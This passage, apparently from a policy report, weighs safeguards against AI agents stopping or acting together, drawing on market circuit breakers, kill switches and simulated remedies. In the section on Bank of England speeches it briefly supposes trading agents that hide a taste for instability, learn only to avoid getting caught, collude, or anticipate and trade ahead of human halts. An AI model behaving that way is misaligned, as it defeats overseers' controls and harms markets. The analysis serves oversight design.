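The third case has a precedent in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the first condition still held in many places because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. The relevant measure is the share of a service that stops, which a count of machines can badly understate. The second condition held because the update reached every customer computer that was online and running the affected software.

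The third condition did not hold, because one computer's crash did not cause another's. The fourth caused the most damage, because technicians had to restart many of the computers by hand even though CrowdStrike corrected the update within an hour and a half. The company reported on 25 July, six days after the crash, that more than 97% of its Windows software was running again.

The failure of an AI provider could stop many agents in the same way. The Financial Policy Committee cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, and the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms thought they understood these outside systems in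 depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

A firm whose provider fails can switch to another, but many firms may switch at once and overload the remaining providers. Suppose three equal providers each run at 75% of capacity. If one fails and its customers move evenly to the other two, the load on each grows by half, to 112.5% of capacity. If the normal load were 60%, it would rise to only 90%. The remaining providers can absorb all the customers only if the normal load is no more than two-thirds of capacity.

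Customers who switch providers during an outage therefore add load to the remaining ones, which did not happen in the CrowdStrike outage. A surviving provider would probably reject some requests to protect its servers. That would be withdrawal in the strict sense, because a working system would be stopping at a limit. An outage at one company could set off withdrawals at the others. Members of the Bank's expert group saw few alternatives in this part of the market. A workshop described in the June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) concluded that concentration arises from the nature of AI provision, especially for models and computing power.

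A faulty update can cause agents to make the same error without withdrawing. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong because their screens went blue. But if a model update made lending agents reject 5% more applicants, every agent would keep working and staff might not notice for weeks.

### Losses, prices and spare copies

One objection to the comparison is that market makers leave to avoid losses, which most AI agents do not bear. A customer-service agent that keeps answering in a crisis does not end up with shares that nobody will buy, so it may have no reason to stop.

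The programs that pulled back in May 2010 had nothing to lose either, but the firms that ran them did, and had written in limits to protect themselves. A company that could be sued over bad medical advice has a similar reason to make its agents halt or hand over. The Financial Policy Committee wants rapid answers about who is liable for what agents do. Once companies know that they will pay for mistakes, they may choose stricter limits, and many may tighten them at the same time after one well-publicised accident.

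An agent can also be more cautious than its user. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent bought from an outside vendor may tolerate particular risks very differently from the firm that uses it, and that the firm may find the difference hard to spot or correct. The agent might then stop when the firm would prefer it to continue, and so might every other copy the vendor has sold.

These replies explain why AI agents might share a trigger, but they do not show that one agent's exit would cause others to leave. A market maker's expected loss grows as others leave, but a customer-service agent faces no such loss when another company's agent halts. The objection therefore weakens the case for withdrawal feedback and strategic runs in most services. Bank deposits are an exception, because the last depositors to withdraw from a failing bank may lose money.

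A related objection is that few services have a price that reacts within seconds. A trading program's exit affects its rivals almost immediately, but a hospital's queue grows over hours and an insurer's backlog over days, which gives managers time to intervene.

Some services have other fast signals. An agent that depends on another agent's reply may halt if the reply takes too long, and the agents waiting for it may then halt too. Requests sent to a backup provider can overload it within seconds. Such chains are more plausible among agents that work for one another than among agents that each serve a separate customer. Many services have no fast signal, and in those a common trigger would have to cause nearly all the damage.

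The lack of a price also slows recovery. On 6 May 2010, low prices rewarded anyone willing to buy, and most shares recovered within half an hour. A free nurse gets no such reward for answering a telephone line with 840 people waiting. Services without prices that adjust quickly may therefore be less prone to cascades than markets, but slower to recover when agents withdraw together.

Finally, an operator can copy an AI agent in seconds, whereas a new market maker needs capital and a new nurse needs years of training. Copying helps if agents stopped because there were too few of them or because a few machines failed. It does not help if they stopped at a shared limit, since the new copies would stop there too, or if the provider has run out of computing power, since every copy needs some.

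## How circuit breakers have worked in markets

An exchange cannot order voluntary market makers back once they have reached a shared limit, but it can stop trading for everyone until they are ready to return. A circuit breaker does this automatically when prices cross a set threshold. Other safeguards act on single firms, such as a kill switch, which stops a firm's activity, and a duty to quote, which requires a market maker to stay in the market.

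| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its last close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Gives people time to check information and lets orders gather |
| US price band | Offers to sell a large company's share sit unfilled for 15 seconds at 5% below its recent average price, or bids at 5% above it | Trading in that share stops for five minutes | Prevents trades at absurd prices and lets orders gather |
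| Futures exchange's short pause | The price moves very far in a very short time | Trading stops for a few seconds | Interrupts a chain of automatic orders |
| Kill switch | Somebody detects a fault, or a firm breaches a limit | One firm's orders leave the book | Stops a faulty program |
| Duty to quote | None, since it applies all day with exceptions | A market maker keeps bids and offers in the book | Keeps liquidity available |

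### Halting the whole market

American exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote for the SEC with advisers from large trading firms, traces how their thresholds have changed since.

| Rules from | First halt | Second halt | Close for the day |
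|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12%, one hour | 19%, two hours | No separate threshold |
| 1997 | 5.4%, 30 minutes | 8.5%, one hour | If the second halt came in the last hour |
| 1998 | 10%, up to one hour | 20%, up to two hours | 30% |
| 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |

Before 1998 the rules set thresholds in index points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. On 27 October 1997 the first halt began when the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, prices kept falling, and the second halt closed the market for the day with the index down about 7%. SEC staff found little evidence that liquidity had been running out. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

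The 1998 thresholds did not halt trading in the flash crash of May 2010, because the Dow fell about 9% and the first halt required a 10% fall. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

Under current rules, a computer system checks every second how far the S&P 500 has moved from its previous close. Falls of 7% and 13% can each halt trading once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m., while a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. After a halt, trading in each stock restarts with an auction that sets a single price for the accumulated orders.

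### Price bands for single shares

A second system, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), covers shares and exchange-traded funds individually. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the rules. Trades must stay within 5% of a reference price for a large company's share, or 10% for a smaller company's. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. These bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

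If a large company's reference price is $25.00, the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the lowest legal price, a 15-second "limit state" begins. It ends if buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and 10,763 of them led to pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. In the other 89%, buyers took the offers or sellers withdrew them within 15 seconds.

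The automatic pause responds to pressure at the band, not to an absence of buyers. Suppose the best bid falls to $23.50 while the lowest offer stays at $24.50. The remaining buyers are outside the band and cannot trade, but no limit state begins. The rules call this a straddle state, in which the exchange may pause trading but does not have to. Straddle states are the closest these rules come to detecting withdrawal, but they would make a poor automatic trigger. There were 1,038,459 in 2025, almost a hundred for every pause. Nearly two-thirds were in smaller companies' shares, where wide spreads are common on ordinary days.

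American exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for it, generally 20% wide on each side. Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches a band. The main exchange can still halt the share, which then stays closed until the overnight session ends, when more traders are likely to be present.

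### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The futures exchange in Chicago uses much shorter pauses. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes its current system, velocity logic, which detects large price moves over extremely short periods. An earlier system stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. during the flash crash. According to FOW, selling pressure then eased, buyers became more active, and the price began to recover.

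One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since a price that has dropped so fast might have rebounded anyway. But the fund company's program still had more than half of its contracts to sell, and it kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. The recovery therefore came from returning buyers. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported the regulators' finding that spreads quickly returned to normal after the pause.

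A person cannot check the news in five seconds, but a program can recalculate its prices many times. The pause also interrupted withdrawal feedback, because no new trade could make prices look more volatile during those seconds. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. The pause applied only to futures, and the worst of the withdrawal from shares came later.

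A short trading pause can itself remove quotes. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, when a pause in futures spreads to the related options, the exchange cancels all standing "mass quotes", the large batches of bids and offers that options market makers post together. It rejects new mass quotes until a few seconds after futures trading resumes. This protects market makers from trading at outdated prices, but it leaves the options book thinner until they quote again.

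### Kill switches

On 1 August 2012, after the American market maker Knight Capital installed new software, old code left on one of its servers began sending unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A market-wide halt would have been the wrong response because it would also have stopped other firms' programs, which were working properly.

An SEC rule from November 2010 already required brokers to block orders that looked erroneous or exceeded preset financial limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade with algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange at once.

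A kill switch makes sense for a fault at one firm, but if many firms set theirs to trigger automatically at similar losses, one price move could cause a correlated withdrawal.

### Duties that lapse in a crisis

After May 2010, American regulators banned stub quotes, the placeholder bids that had led to trades at a penny. The ban prevents absurd trades but does little to keep market makers near the current price. A registered market maker in a large company's stock can still meet its duty to quote with a bid of $92 when the best price is $100. If the reference price is also $100, the 5% price band forbids trades below $95, so that bid cannot be filled.

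The European rules require more in normal conditions. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm whose algorithms regularly make a market must sign an agreement with the exchange and post competitive bids and offers of similar size for at least half of the trading day. The firm could therefore be absent for more than four hours of an eight-and-a-half-hour day.

The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances, including war, disorderly trading, technical problems such as a faulty data feed, and extreme volatility that sets off pauses in most of an exchange's shares. A firm may also stop if problems with capital or margin prevent it from managing its risk prudently. Many of these exceptions match the reasons American firms gave for pulling back in May 2010, so the duty would probably not have bound them at the worst moment.

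One argument for the exceptions is that a market maker that had to buy throughout a crash could fail, which would remove its liquidity for much longer. MiFID II instead relies partly on payment, by requiring exchanges to offer incentives for quoting in stressed conditions, including when trading resumes after a pause. The size of the incentives matters more than the wording of the duty. In Bellia and colleagues' study of French shares before MiFID II, the exchange's small rebates did not stop designated market makers from selling when many shares fell together.

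### Halts that spread through funds, 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after a slump in Chinese shares, American shares opened sharply lower and the price bands triggered trading pauses across the market. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributed 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single one. An estimate reported by Markets Media attributed about 85% of the day's halts to these products, which would be about 1,090, or more than three per product. Some funds also traded far below the value of their holdings.

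Trading firms usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund trades at $90 and its holdings are worth $96, a firm can buy the fund, sell the shares the fund holds, and keep the difference. It cannot complete that trade when trading in some of those shares is paused.

Suppose a fund owns one share in each of ten companies. Seven are trading and together cost $66. The other three are paused. They last traded at $10 each and might reopen anywhere from $8 to $10. The fund appears to be worth $96 but may be worth only $90, so a cautious market maker will not bid more than $90. If the fund's reference price is $96, today's 5% band blocks trades below $91.20. Sellers lower their offers to that price, no buyer accepts, and after 15 seconds trading in the fund pauses too. Market makers that use the fund to hedge other positions then lose their hedge.

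The pause was meant to give traders time to check information, but it deprived them of some. The bands at the opening were wider in 2015 than they are now, but the same thing could still happen. The SEC, concerned about further effects, commissioned a study of options and futures linked to the halted shares and published it in 2017. According to the law firm Katten, SEC staff also pointed out that exchanges lacked a uniform approach.

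### The magnet effect

A trading halt can change behaviour before it starts. In the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it begins, and their orders push the price to the threshold that triggers it.

Suppose a breaker stops trading when an index that started the day at 100 reaches 93. It now stands at 94 and is equally likely to move next to 95 or 93. An investor has to sell soon to make a payment. Without a breaker, waiting brings 94 on average, the same as selling now. With the breaker, the investor is locked in if the index reaches 93, and a missed payment costs the equivalent of another 2. Waiting now brings

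½ × 95 + ½ × (93 − 2) = 93

so the investor sells at once. If ten investors are in this position and each sale lowers the index by 0.1, their sales take it to 93. A halt that had a 50% chance of happening is now certain. At 98, the same investors would have had no reason to hurry.

Market makers have a similar reason to leave early. A fast market maker may expect to hold what it buys for five seconds, but a halt could make it hold for 15 minutes, 180 times as long. If the typical price move grows with the square root of time, its risk is about 13 times as large (√180). It should therefore bid less as the threshold approaches, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

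The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the basic theory in 1994. Traders who fear that a halt will shut them out trade earlier, even at a worse price, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model in which no one faces a payment deadline. Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. Nobody can reduce a position during a halt, so the optimists cut their borrowing as the market nears the threshold that triggers one. This leaves pessimists to set the price. Volatility and trading both rise sharply near the threshold, and the economists report that market data support these predictions. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that simply having a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices.

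Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing runs in which investors sell because others might. That motive disappears during a halt because nobody can sell ahead of anyone else. But it is strongest just before the halt, and whether a breaker helps depends partly on how many investors expect the halt.

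### China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

China's breaker is the best-known suspected case of the magnet effect. From the start of 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the index reached the 7% threshold after only about two minutes of trading following the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

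Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Two days of trading in an already falling market are weak evidence about cause, but the design gave investors a reason to rush to sell. After the first halt, they knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. In the United States the equivalent gap is 13 points. The American rules that failed in October 1997 stopped trading at falls of about 4.5% and 7%, almost the same thresholds as China's.

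South Korea has used its circuit breakers far more often. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% or 15%, then holds a ten-minute auction. A 20% fall closes the market, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, three minutes after the market opened, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

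Korea also has a "sidecar", which restricts only program trading, where computers send orders for many shares together. If KOSPI futures rise or fall 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

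On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar suspended program trading, until they reached the 8% threshold for a full halt. Critics cited by Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, argue that investors rush to place orders before the suspension and that programs' unfilled orders build up during it. The sequence of events cannot establish either effect, because any steep fall passes 5% on its way to 8%. It does show that restraining programs for five minutes is not enough to stop a broad decline while everyone else can still sell.

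### The four American halts of March 2020

American exchanges used the 7% halt four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic. The falls in the table are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
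| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

All four halts worked mechanically. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The MWCB Working Group also found that on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts had not driven most traders away.

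The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its evidence that they calmed the market is weaker than its evidence that they operated smoothly. Quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed, but volatility in company shares settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring. It came close to January's level only for funds. The exchanges were also reviewing their own rules, with advisers from market makers such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street.

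*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes around the halts with changes elsewhere and finds a more mixed result. Volatility and spreads rose right after markets reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also judged the halts a success in a study announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. On average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, though Investment Executive noted that the study also found wider spreads. The halts seem to have brought buyers back, but at wider spreads. They did not stop the declines, since the index went below the 7% threshold after every halt.

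The working group also saw no magnet effect. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the first threshold at 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the second at 13%. These two days are weak evidence against the effect, because the theory predicts that selling speeds up near a threshold, not that every large fall reaches one. Of the five days on which the index fell at least 6% after the price bands took effect, four reached 7%. That pattern fits a magnet effect, but a few days of panic would also produce it.

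The timing of the halts limits what anyone can learn from them. Three came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen by their 5% overnight limit, so traders had little chance to react to an approaching threshold. Only the 18 March halt followed a gradual slide, which lasted about two hours. Just before that halt, between 12:50 and 12:55, the quantity available at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of shares and funds, so market makers had not abandoned those prices as the threshold approached. They might still have reduced their orders at prices further from the best, as happened in the flash crash.

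### Choosing the trigger, reach, length and restart

Every automatic halt described here is triggered by prices rather than directly by a loss of depth, so market makers can withdraw much of their liquidity before a halt begins. In April 2025, depth in S&P 500 futures fell by about three-quarters without a market-wide halt. That was probably the right outcome, because a depth trigger would have stopped a working market, and market makers could have set it off just by posting smaller offers.

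A price trigger must also use a price that a brief shortage of orders cannot distort. The MWCB Working Group considered using S&P 500 futures or a large fund instead of the index, but its industry members preferred the index because the price of a single product can temporarily diverge from the value of the underlying shares. The flash crash, for example, started in a single futures contract.

How widely a halt should apply depends on what else traders need to set prices. August 2015 suggests that halting the shares a fund holds while the fund itself keeps trading can make the fund's price less reliable. In 2010, futures paused while shares did not. Even in March 2020, coordination was imperfect. The futures exchange halted trading manually about a minute after each halt in shares, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the four gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived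 too late. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* proposes extending coordinated halts to the hours before the stock market opens. Optiver is a market maker and would benefit from being able to hedge, but the overnight limits of March 2020 support its point. Once futures had fallen 5%, their price could not show how much further traders expected shares to fall. The futures exchange has since widened that limit to 7%.

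The right length for a trading halt depends on why market makers left. A few seconds may be enough if programs have reacted to one another's trades. If market makers doubt a data feed, somebody has to check it, which takes minutes. A 15-minute halt cannot resolve uncertainty about a pandemic, and longer halts keep investors from money they may need. American exchanges cut the first halt from an hour to 30 minutes in 1996, saying that better technology let them handle large order imbalances sooner. When a major share in Hong Kong moves too far within five minutes, Lee reports, it can keep trading for the next five minutes, but only within a fixed price range.

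A bad restart can set off another halt. In March 2020 some exchanges limited how far a fund's price could move in the reopening auction, and extended the auction if orders would have pushed the price past the limit. Funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes than funds on Nasdaq, which did not extend its auctions in this way. The funds may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach. After March 2020, the rules also changed so that futures resume five minutes before shares, which gives traders a current price to guide them in the auctions.

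A reopening auction still needs bidders. In almost every group of shares and funds, the five most active firms accounted for a larger part of reopening auctions than of ordinary openings. Registered market makers in the US have no duty to quote during a halt, and the duty resumes only after the share's first trade on its main exchange. The restart therefore depends heavily on a few firms that don't have to take part.

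## Safeguards against AI agents stopping or acting together

Officials have begun to ask whether AI agents need their own circuit breakers. In June 2026 Breeden raised, as a question for research, the idea of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden did not suggest a threshold, how long a halt should last or who should run the guardrails. Breeden also asked whether developers could build public policy aims into agents' goals.

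A person could also approve everything an agent does, but Breeden thinks this is probably unrealistic. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. The firm would need 17 reviewers for that agent, and the agent would stop whenever they fell behind. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, one reviewer could cover six agents.

### Kill switches, rule books and a human fallback

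In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. "Val" trades on estimates of what assets are worth, and "Flo" trades on predictions of what other traders will do.

Val might be brittle, so that a tiny change in prices could flip it from buying to heavy selling. Researchers have similarly made image-recognition programs mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Val might also fail to adapt when the market changed. Hall saw no complete cure for either weakness and concluded that such agents need internal limits on risk and losses, human oversight, and a kill switch.

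Flo might learn that unstable markets are profitable and start to make shocks worse, yet show no sign of this on ordinary days. Hall suggested training such agents on the market's rule book, then testing whether they had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. A safer approach is to let neural networks look for trading signals but leave the trading to simpler, more predictable programs. Hall understood that firms were already doing this in 2024.

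Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech of 11 November 2026 in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision.

The economist Brunnermeier (2026) is more sceptical about emergency switches. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, considers a future in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people cannot reliably anticipate the agents. Brunnermeier argues that circuit breakers and kill switches would then be "partly an illusion". For example, agents could predict when people will stop the market and trade just before, as in the magnet effect.

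Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback, but calls the analysis speculative and deliberately focused on extreme scenarios. The fallback would probably not survive without support because, as Hall pointed out, money moves to whoever performs best, so people leave any market in which programs outperform them. Early in Hall's career, traders raced to react to economic data by hand, but nobody sensible now expects to profit that way.

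Somebody would therefore have to pay people to keep trading in calm years, much as exchanges pay designated market makers. Segmentation also thins each market. If ten market makers split into two groups of five, the 2,000-share order from the earlier example moves the price by four cents instead of two.

### When stopping the agents makes things worse

Halting agents helps when their actions cause harm, as when a faulty model sends unintended orders. But if the harm comes from agents withdrawing a service, halting them removes whatever service is left.

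On the medical telephone line described earlier, the nurses fell 280 callers an hour behind during the unfamiliar illness. If a regulator stopped the agents because they were handing over too many cases, all 1,000 calls an hour would go to nurses who can handle 120. The queue would grow by 880 an hour, and after three hours 2,640 people would be waiting instead of 840.

Market halts avoid this problem because they also suspend demand. Sellers cannot sell during the 15 minutes that trading is closed, so nobody needs the missing buyers. A halt can work the same way for agents that pay invoices or approve loans, provided the customers can wait. It would not suspend demand for agents that answer medical calls, because people with chest pain will keep calling.

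Limits on individual agents have a different drawback. Hall recommended tightly monitored risk and stop-loss limits for trading agents, but also warned that similar practices can make traders act together. High-frequency firms have set off waves of selling in this way, and Hall was concerned that algorithms with much larger positions might do the same. A limit makes each firm safer, but identical limits create a common trigger, as with the twenty market makers that all left at 2.1.

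Regulators can reduce this conflict by requiring every firm to have a limit without prescribing the number. The same applies to rule books. While noting that regulators could order firms to train agents on a particular text, Hall preferred to let each firm adapt the rules to its own models. This would also leave the agents somewhat less alike.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring and intervening while agents are running do not change the probability that an irreversible disaster eventually happens. Only measures taken beforehand change it, such as removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action. This result depends on their assumption that controls cannot affect when the irreversible step occurs. If a bank holds every large payment for an hour before sending it, the payment can be cancelled during that hour, so monitoring can still help there.

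### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The table separates experience with each safeguard elsewhere from evidence about AI agents.

| Failure | Safeguard | Experience elsewhere | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents across a market do harm by acting | Market-wide pause | Used on exchanges | Proposed |
| One firm's agent does harm by acting | Kill switch | EU rules require one for algorithmic trading | Proposed for AI trading agents specifically |
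| Agents sell together | Varied limits, slower sales, a cap on total trading | Institutions already split large sales | Simulated |
| Agents stop supplying a service | Reserve capacity | Used in Ukrainian banking | Proposed |
| Agents stop supplying a service | Duty to keep serving | Used for market makers, with exceptions | Untested analogy |
| Agents stop supplying a service | Gradual reduction | Market makers sometimes cut their offers before leaving | Untested analogy |
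| An update contains a fault | Staggered release | Common in software | Untested against joint withdrawal |
| A provider or model fails | Fallback model | Backup systems are common in computing | Untested in a failure of many firms |
| One model misleads its users | Several models | Firms use several suppliers for other goods | Simulated |

Reserve capacity is the most direct safeguard against lost service. If on-call nurses arrived after one hour and could handle another 280 calls an hour, the queue would stop growing at 280 calls. They would be idle on most days, so a service under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to do without them. Hall cited work by the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who found that healthy natural systems balance efficiency against the reserves that let them absorb shocks.

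Breeden raised several backup options for financial firms, mainly with cyber-attacks in mind. Important firms might need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. One institution might also take over another's basic functions, as in the Power Banking programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. For AI agents, a backup has to differ from the original in whatever caused the failure, because a second set of agents with the same risk limit would stop at the same point.

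A duty to keep serving would be modeled on exchanges' agreements with designated market makers. The company running the service would need to bear the duty, and could meet it with agents, staff or a simpler program. If the agents themselves had to answer every request, they might all give wrong answers at once instead of all withdrawing, because an agent that had flagged its data as possibly wrong would still have to answer. The market record also suggests that exempting extreme conditions from the duty would remove much of its benefit.

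Agents that reduce their work gradually give replacements time to arrive. Suppose agents handle 800 requests an hour, staff can absorb 100 more an hour than usual, and full replacements take three hours to arrive. If all the agents stop at once, the backlog reaches 2,100. If they instead cut their work by 200 requests an hour at the start of each hour, it reaches 100 + 300 + 500 = 900. Meanwhile, the agents keep doing some of the work they had reason to stop, so they should give up the riskiest tasks first.

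Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few customers first and waiting before releasing it to the rest. If 1% of agents receive the update first and stop working, staff can probably cover for them. But a fault that appears only under stress could go unnoticed if the trial period is calm. Waiting is also risky for security fixes because, as Breeden explained, attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs. Still, developers cannot simply delay ordinary updates and rush all security updates, because the CrowdStrike failure came from a security product.

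The fallback model a firm needs depends on the fault. The previous version of the same model protects against a bad update, but not against the failure of the company that hosts both versions. A model from another provider protects against either fault, unless so many firms switch at once that that provider runs out of capacity.

### Varied limits, slower sales and a cap

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* tests remedies in the most detail, using the same simulation used to trace market-wide selling to shared risk rules. It compares a market with each remedy to an unprotected market with the same price history, clients and views, so only the remedy differs. Agents managed 5% of the market. The results below show how much each remedy changed the five-day market-wide fall caused by agents, in the worst 1% of cases.

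| Remedy | Change in worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0%, ± 5 |
| Views that depend more on each client's circumstances | +6%, ± 3 |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12%, ± 4 |
| Sales spread over five days | −24%, ± 6 |
| Sales spread over ten days | −36%, ± 10 |
| A cap on agents' total trading | −35%, ± 4 |
| Varied risk settings | −52%, ± 6 |
| Varied settings, five-day sales and the cap together | −63%, ± 4 |
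| The same three with ten providers and more personal views | −62%, ± 8 |

The three remedies that changed agents' views did not reduce the fall, because agents mostly use these views to move money between shares. Adding random noise to the views was the worst remedy. At the highest noise setting, agents traded so often that their clients were worse off by the equivalent of 2.26 percentage points of return a year.

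Of the three remedies, varying the agents' settings reduced the fall most, by 52%. Agents differed in the volatility they aimed for, how far back they looked to estimate it, and the loss at which they cut exposure. If the reductions from varied settings, five-day sales and the cap had compounded, the remaining fall would have been 0.48 × 0.76 × 0.65 = 24% of the original, a reduction of 76%. The actual reduction was 63%, so the remedies' effects partly overlapped.

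The cap, which the paper calls a participation breaker, slows agents down instead of stopping them. The version combined with the other remedies, varied settings and slower sales, takes effect when agents' total trading exceeds 20% of normal daily volume. It then limits them to 10% a day, so selling 30% of a day's volume takes three days. On its own, this version restricted trading on 14.6% of days, and a stricter one did so on 54.4%. Combined with the other remedies, it restricted trading on only 0.7% of days.

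Slower sales help partly because the price recovers between them. If a fraction ψ of the price effect fades each day, and agents spread a sale evenly over H days, then in a simplified version of the model

largest price effect = [1 − (1 − ψ)<sup>H</sup>] ÷ (ψH)

as a share of the effect of selling everything at once. With ψ = 0.05, the result is 0.90 for five days and 0.80 for ten. The full simulation showed larger benefits, partly because smaller price falls set off fewer further sales. The measure itself may also flatter this remedy, since it counts falls over five days, and agents that sell over ten days do half of their selling outside any such window.

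The more effective safeguard depended on the agents' risk rule. When every agent aimed for a volatility target, varying their settings reduced the fall by 65%, compared with 19% from spreading sales over five days. Spreading sales reduced the fall by 34% when every agent cut exposure after a large loss, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Agents with volatility targets mostly react to turbulence they did not cause, which slower trading cannot remove. Loss rules cause large, sudden sales, and their triggers already vary because clients hold different amounts of shares.

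The combined remedy reduced the worst-case fall by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. In the replays of seven real declines, with agents managing 10% of the market, it reduced the largest price drop that agents caused by 62% on average. That drop is not measured over a five-day window, so the benefit is not just a result of how the fall was measured. For the 2020 crash, the remedy reduced the amount agents added to the total decline from 8.58 percentage points to 2.52, but with a margin of ± 2.63 points.

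These remedies can conflict with a client's interests. An agent cuts exposure after a loss to protect its client, and a cap leaves the client exposed for longer. The paper found no measurable cost to clients on average, but a few may still have been harmed because they could not cut their exposure at a bad moment. Varied limits seem fairer because every client still has one, though some clients' limits would suit the system better than the client. The paper suggests that supervisors should treat these settings as a matter of financial stability.

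The simulated agents cannot anticipate the cap, but real investors who expected one might sell early, as they may before a trading halt. The simulation models selling, so its results apply only by analogy to agents that stop providing a service. Varied limits would be the easiest of the three remedies to apply to such agents, because they do not require any agent to keep working beyond its limit.

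### How a cap could run on private totals

To apply the cap, somebody has to know how much all the agents are trading, but each investment platform sees only its own clients and cannot share their records. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* points out that the cap needs only totals. The paper describes the process in these steps:

1. Each platform calculates every client's net trade and limits how much any one client can contribute to the total.
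2. The platform adds up its clients' trades.
3. The platforms combine their sums using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the grand total.
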